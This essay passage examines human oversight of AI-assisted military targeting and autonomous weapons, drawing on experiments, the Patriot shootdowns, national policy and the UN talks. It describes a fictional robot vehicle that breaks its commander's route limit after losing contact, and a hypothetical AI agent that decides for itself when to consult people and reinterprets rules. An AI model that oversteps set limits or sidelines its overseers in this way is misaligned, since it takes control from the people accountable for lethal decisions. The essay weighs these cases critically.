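*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched for targets by day and by night, with and without the system's boxes marking figures. The boxes helped them detect more targets, particularly at night. The soldiers were also better at telling friend from enemy among marked figures than among unmarked ones.

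The researchers sometimes set the software to detect enemies more readily than friends, or friends more readily than enemies, so a box gave a clue to a figure's identity as well as its position. For example, if a scene has equal numbers of each and the software marks 90% of the enemies but only 45% of the friends, a marked figure is twice as likely to be an enemy as a friend, even before the soldier looks at the uniform. The soldiers became more inclined to say "enemy" when the boxes favoured enemies, but they adjusted less than the odds justified. Hollands told Motherboard that people were more likely to follow the bias if the researchers had told them about it.

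Whether that is good depends on how many of the people present are enemies. Suppose the software is set to lean towards marking people as enemies, and the scene contains one enemy and nine civilians. With the same detection rates, only about 18% of the marked figures would be enemies, so a soldier who treats every box as a strong hint will shoot the wrong people. The soldier needs to know both how the software is biased and what share of the people in the scene are likely to be enemies.

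Even so, this is a promising way to divide the work. The software helps with detection, where people miss things in the dark, and the soldier still sees the figure directly and identifies it. But the software may not always help. In an undersea search task described in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, similar markers did not improve performance when operators were alert, and tired operators became more confident in their false alarms.

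### Two heads against the better one

If software is already more accurate than people, adding a person can make the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

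The result depended on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding people made it worse by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

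Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong moments. By this reasoning, an officer who knows the town might improve on software that looks for suspicious behaviour. But an officer who has never seen a particular launcher might only make identification less accurate by overruling software trained on hundreds of pictures of it.

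The pattern holds for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they do with the rifle sight, though these comparisons can't show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

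These averages don't settle whether an army should drop its reviewers. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with war, and most measured overall performance, which may give the two kinds of error equal weight. An army might reasonably accept missing several launchers to avoid killing one family. In most of the 2024 experiments people also made the final choice themselves, whereas an officer who can only approve or refuse proposals can't add a wrong target to the list. He can make the list worse only by refusing real targets, which hurts the army but doesn't kill a bystander.

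### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows how a human check can fail in combat. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic signal to identify the aircraft but got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had lost power. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

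The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows that the Patriot crew had few ways to check the computer. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They also had not received the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the Patriot, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

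In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, explains that commanders added another human check after this accident. They kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any launch. Then radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own sensor found a US Navy F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor hit the plane, killing the pilot.

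The Patriot worked well against missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly stopped at least eight. Hawley counts 11 engagements, so the two friendly aircraft were 18% of the targets it fired at. The computer rarely mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, but it had many opportunities to do so, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,500 for every enemy missile.

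The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews were too passive, but he doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. An American general asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

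After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. No further accidents followed, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. If Iraq had launched more of them, the new rule might have led to deaths on the ground. In this kind of defence, careful review may take too long for the weapon to be useful.

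### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

Most proposed targets are not about to hit the reviewer, so an army can usually choose how long a review lasts. This is what different choices would cost in working time, if each person reviews targets for eight hours a day:

| Time per target | 1,000 targets a day | 3,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours (1 person) | 17 hours (3 people) |
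| 5 minutes | 83 hours (11 people) | 250 hours (32 people) |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours (63 people) | 1,500 hours (188 people) |

One Israeli officer said he spent twenty seconds on each target in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. The European general's ambition is 3,000 targets a day.

An army that can attack 1,000 targets a day can surely find 63 reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adding 63 reviewers would bring the total to 83, less than 5% of the earlier number. If officers in a long-planned campaign have only seconds to review each target, it is because their commanders chose to use fewer reviewers or to hurry.

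Adding staff can't always make up for a lack of time. If the truck below the hillside will drive away in five minutes, a half-hour review is useless however many people are available. Extra time also helps little if the reviewer only rereads the same record, since the outdated entry for the school at Minab would have looked just as convincing after half an hour.

An army could spend more time reviewing some targets than others. Spending five minutes on each of 900 routine targets and three hours on each of the 100 most doubtful would take 375 hours, compared with 500 hours for spending 30 minutes on all 1,000. But someone has to know which 100 are doubtful, and a target the machine got wrong with high confidence would be classed as routine and get only five minutes of review.

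### What makes a review better

Defenders of human review can fairly say that the Patriot crews and Holbrook's participants worked under poor conditions, and that armies could provide better ones. The evidence for the proposed improvements is uneven.

A general warning that the machine makes mistakes is easy to give but doesn't seem to help much at the moment of decision. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants classified images made of dark and light cells, using software that gave wrong advice on one kind of image. Warned participants got 32% of those images wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working without the software. In a second phase, the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without, so a warning may help people avoid permanently picking up the software's bias. *Interacting with fallible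 AI* (2025) found that encouraging distrust of wrong image labels didn't improve performance. This isn't surprising, because a general warning doesn't show people which answers are wrong.

Another proposal is for reviewers to judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found in face-matching experiments that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that using the AI only as a second opinion reduces the drop. But the people in the drone and aircraft experiments also gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned it. An army could go further by requiring the officer to write down which features identify the launcher before the software's label appears. Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as a compulsory pause for thought, though the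 evidence they cite comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals.

The evidence is better for telling reviewers how reliable the software is. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that an adviser had been thoroughly tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. Showing reviewers how uncertain the software is about each target might be even more useful. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) tested an image classifier that requested help when its confidence was low. People over-relied and under-relied on it less often, but each round had only eight participants. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of many experiments found no significant benefit from showing confidence scores. Scores are also dangerous when they are wrong, and those from the Air Force targeting program were too high.

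The evidence on whether explanations help is also mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The results may differ because newer AI can give reasons in ordinary language. A reason helps a reviewer most when he can check it. An analyst who is told "the truck stopped at this warehouse on Tuesday" can check Tuesday's video, but he has nothing to look up if he is told only that "the pattern resembles known launch vehicles."

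Training probably helps if it includes the machine's mistakes. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's researchers recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Patriot instructors added similar incidents to their training and began teaching crews how to question the computer. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly in situations the crew hadn't practised. He blamed short courses and a personnel system that moved people on before they became experts.

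Better software makes its mistakes harder for reviewers to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people follow wrong advice more often when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 300 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, just as people searching for something rare learn to stop looking. An army could counter this by mixing in proposals it knows are false. If a reviewer approved one, the army would remove it before it reached a weapon. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many mistakes they catch.

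People may find it easier to reject a machine's moral advice than its factual claims. In the field study described in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), participants facing ethical military decisions often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. But an officer who would never rely on a computer to judge whether a killing is justified may still believe it when it mistakenly labels drainpipes as a launcher.

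Giving reviewers evidence independent of the software is the improvement with the strongest rationale, though the evidence that it would help comes mostly from accidents. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had seen the wider air picture. An experiment could test this directly by giving one group of officers only the software's evidence, and another group the same evidence plus live video or a phone line to someone who knows the area.

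## Where should human judgement enter the process?

The reviewers in the last section entered the process near the end, after software had found a target. People can also get involved earlier, by choosing the target themselves or deciding in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. They can also watch a weapon that is already attacking and stop it if something looks wrong. No single arrangement suits every setting, and governments that agree on the need for human judgement still disagree about when people must exercise it.

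### Four ways to divide an attack

| Arrangement | What people judge | Cost in speed | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | Whether to attack this target now | Seconds to hours per target | Planned strikes; a city street, if the person has a live view |
| A person supervises and can veto | Whether something has gone wrong | None, unless the person steps in | Missile defence |
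| People set the target type, area and duration beforehand | What counts as a target, and what else might be in the area | Planning time, but none during the attack | Open sea; remote radar sites |
| A person chooses the target and the machine completes the attack | Whether this particular thing is the target | The time a person needs to find it | A city street; places where the enemy jams radio links |

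Suppose four missiles appear 15 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to approve each shot can deal with only two of them before the others hit. A supervisor with a veto doesn't slow the guns down, but has very little time to notice a mistake, as the Patriot crews found. The captain's most useful judgement therefore comes earlier, in deciding whether to switch the guns to automatic. Automatic fire may be sensible in open water during an attack but reckless beside a busy airport.

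A veto also gets weaker as one person supervises more weapons. If an operator watches 12 drones and each sends notice of an attack every two minutes, he receives a notice every ten seconds on average. If he needs 15 seconds to check each one, he would fall behind, and any attacks he hadn't checked in time would go ahead.

At sea, commanders often set limits beforehand because they can't communicate with the weapon, rather than because it must act quickly. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a weapon hunting submarines can't send back a picture and wait for an answer. Its commander can settle most questions in advance because few harmless things resemble a submarine. But a surface ship might travel at 30 kilometres an hour, so if a drone has a working radio link, a person usually has time to review the target before the drone attacks.

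Limits set beforehand are least reliable on a city street, where builders and rocket crews drive the same kinds of truck and a road that is empty at dawn may be full of children by eight. Someone needs to look at the particular truck shortly before the attack. On the hillside, software could flag the forty trucks, the spotter could identify the crew and mark their truck, and a guided missile could strike it. The spotter should also be able to divert the missile if somebody walks up to the truck. This plan combines several of the arrangements, as most sensible plans probably would.

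### Control that ends at launch

The campaigner Richard Moyes introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted it to apply to every individual attack. Wood (2026) objects that this would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. It would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps even ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. Wood argues that people can control a weapon through the conditions they set before launch, even if nobody can contact it afterwards.

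Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, or require more of its sensors to agree before it attacks.

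Such limits can have a large effect. Suppose bulldozers pass through the search area twice an hour by day and once every ten hours at night, and the weapon mistakes one in 20 of them for a tank. An hour-long search would hit a bulldozer in about one in ten missions by day and one in 200 at night. By searching only at night, the commander cuts the risk to bulldozer drivers by a factor of 20 with the same weapon, provided he is right about when they work.

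Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people only need to be in the policy loop. He compares this to a man setting the thermostat in his office. The thermostat can't adjust for a visitor whose illness makes cold dangerous, but the man still controls the temperature, and if the cold harms the visitor, he is at fault for not having thought of that possibility.

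This notion of control is undemanding. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it and is using it criminally. If so, meaningful control over a weapon doesn't ensure the safety of the people it might hit. Wood accepts that his argument doesn't show that any particular use of these weapons is right. The people who deploy them must also be competent and act in good faith, and he would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field.

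The delay between launch and impact is a further difficulty. Wood compares launching an autonomous weapon to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, when there might be civilians inside. But the soldier saw the gunfire seconds ago, while a weapon that searches for three hours relies on its commander's earlier understanding of a place that may have changed since. Wood says that precautions must increase as the delay grows, but in a town it is hard to see what precautions would be enough.

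Wood is more worried about software that only advises than about autonomous weapons. Someone launching an autonomous weapon has to think about bystanders, timing and the weapon's faults beforehand, because there will be no chance to do so later. But someone using a decision-support system often sees the machine's answer first and then has to find reasons to disagree. Wood calls a system "will-offloading" if people defer to it in this way, and says they can end up as "meat-robots pressing buttons".

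The contrast is too simple, because a hurried commander could launch a weapon with last week's settings, and a well-informed analyst could reject a bad proposal. Wood acknowledges that with good design and training, decision support can aid judgement. But he is right that giving only advice doesn't make software safe.

### When software does the intelligence work

If software assembles all the evidence for an attack, much of the judgement has taken place before a person approves it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at PRIO and the University of Iowa, imagines a commander who tells an AI agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to work out which. The agent searches the available cameras and finds that three picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes.

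To get that far, the agent has to make many smaller choices. If radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one moving at 38, the agent must decide whether they are the same vehicle. It can send another drone to look. It may also accept a less certain match because it has a record of tree shade changing a vehicle's apparent colour last time. In older software, programmers fix when the system must consult a person. An agent can decide for itself when to do so, and even if the programmers write a rule about it, a language model may have to interpret the rule.

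Davidovic proposes as a minimum standard that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why an attack hit one target and not another. She compares the final approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out a video that proved the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of what to pass on explains the mistake.

The problem is also older than AI, since the officer who selected the evidence in the comparison was human. Commanders have always relied on summaries from their staff, and at Minab people seem to have passed on an outdated record without an agent's help. But a commander can question a staff officer, and a court can punish that officer. An agent might also make thousands of choices in the time an officer makes ten. In its favour, it could keep a complete record of the reports it discarded, which few officers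 do.

Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents like this, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in ordinary language.

She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She would rather governments stopped treating a human as the main safeguard where that person can't judge effectively, tested people and agents together, and put some rules outside the language model's control. For example, ordinary code could block any attack based on a record that nobody had checked for a year. An agent couldn't reinterpret that rule, even if it rated the mission as urgent.

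### Command instead of control

Armies already use mission command to direct subordinates whom nobody can watch. Under this approach, which began in the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the people carrying it out. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating autonomous machines similarly in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that constant supervision loses the speed that makes the machines useful and depends on radio links an enemy will try to jam.

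Their fictional example is a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the one partly under trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he finds out.

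Continuing was sensible because the vehicle's mission was to save a life. But a weapon that exceeded its limits to complete its mission might leave the area where its commander had judged an attack lawful. An armed force would need a stricter rule for weapons that lose contact, such as breaking off the attack or staying within the original limits. Wood's argument depends on such limits. The example also involves no enemy to identify, so it doesn't show that a machine could safely interpret an order to attack.

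Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a machine but can't share mutual trust with it, as he can with soldiers. Their proposal is still useful because it focuses on what the commander knew and ordered. A commander who decides an operation's purpose and how much risk to civilians to accept makes a more important judgement than an operator who presses "approve" without knowing either.

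### What national rules require

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the setting. Michael Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the directive was revised, and later co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments in the previous section. He told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

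The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in an emergency. Testers must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. The directive leaves room for control through limits set beforehand, as Wood proposes. But it doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, so software that only proposes targets seems to escape these reviews.

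The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

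Specialists disagree about how much the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the definitions rather than replace them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would partly address Davidovic's concern, because the rules would then cover the software that sorts the evidence.

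Congress may also define the standard. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The draft would require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could begin to supply the error rates missing from Heller's comparison of machines with soldiers.

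The rule's effect depends on what counts as a way to intervene. If it means a live radio link, the rule would exclude a weapon that hunts submarines on its own, but if a timer that switches the weapon off is enough, it would exclude very little. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds the budget of the testing office that would enforce the new standards.

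British and NATO wording is just as flexible. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and allows that involvement to take the form of limits set beforehand. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgement and care in all military uses of AI, with clear human responsibility. An officer could not tell from any of these phrases whether he must look at a particular truck before a weapon hits it.

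The Pentagon is preparing to use far more of these machines. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

AI suppliers can also try to decide where human judgement must remain. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance within the United States and in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures unprecedented for a prominent American technology company. The Pentagon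 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and troops need to know that their software won't refuse a lawful order during a battle. But the phrase "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is vague or the government is rewriting its own policy. Whatever happens to Anthropic's contracts, suppliers that accept the phrase are relying on a directive that the Pentagon must now review every year.

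Anthropic's refusal covered only weapons that attack without human involvement, but several outlets reported that American forces were using Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran. If Wood and Davidovic are right, software that helps people choose targets can also displace their judgement, even when a person approves each strike.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They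 include:

- a description of what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon system;
- a statement that the law of war applies to such weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The text doesn't seem to require a person at the moment of attack. Italy's delegate said the text recognises control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which could include limits set before launch. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed other gaps, including whether a weapon may change the limits of its own mission, as the ambulance robot did when it lost contact. Austria complained that a few countries had introduced fundamental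 changes at the last minute.

Governments at the same meeting interpreted the result differently. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to start negotiating an agreement. The United States praised the group's work on human judgement but said it needed more time and probably several more years of talks. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control was important but wanted each country to decide what form it should take, which would leave countries with no shared standard to hold each other to.

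The members met again for a week in November to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a set of rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

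The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop everyone else. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports from Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested combining binding and non-binding parts.

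The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and strict limits on the rest. It had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. Its supporters could try to negotiate a treaty in another forum where Russia would have no veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and those building the most autonomous weapons would probably stay out. South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned in September against moving them to another forum because that could deepen the divisions.

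### Reasons that would survive a better machine

People often defend human control by pointing to things that machines do badly. Someone who wants soldiers to choose targets only because they make fewer mistakes would have to favour machines if a new version made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Similarly, an AI company that refused to supply weapons only because its models weren't reliable enough would lose its reason for refusing if they became reliable enough.

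The sniper argument is an argument from inability. Its third and fourth steps are claims about what machines must do and how long it takes them, and these claims no longer hold for detection. Machines may remain worse than people at judging a crowded street for many years, so an argument from inability can still justify human control there, but only for as long as people are better at it.

Davidovic lists several other reasons for wanting human judgement, including responsibility and dignity. Responsibility matters because nobody can punish a machine, and someone owes an answer to a family whose child has died. This would be true even if machines made very few mistakes. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a weapon's use always follows a chain of human decisions, so there will always be people who are responsible. But the chain can be so long that each person in it blames the next.

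An armed force could make responsibility clear by naming one commander for each mission and giving that commander the information, time and authority to refuse it. The commander might make this decision before launch, so responsibility doesn't always require a person to approve the strike at the last moment. Giving an approver 20 seconds per target isn't enough, because the approver would take the blame for choices they had no means of checking.

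The argument from dignity is that a person's death should matter to whoever decides on it, and it doesn't matter to a machine. This supports having a human judge each person targeted, but it doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. But artillery crews often kill people they have never seen or thought about, so the principle would also condemn much of ordinary warfare. A civilian might also prefer that a machine decide if it was less likely to kill her by mistake.

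Restraint is harder to assess. Scharre's snipers didn't shoot the girl with the goats, although he thinks the law would have let them. Programmers could build some mercy into a machine, and a machine wouldn't kill prisoners out of anger, as soldiers sometimes have. But soldiers can refuse an order. A government that needs thousands of soldiers for a massacre has to persuade or frighten them, and some will disobey or tell a journalist. With obedient machines it would need only a few operators, and fewer still if the machines were better at finding people.
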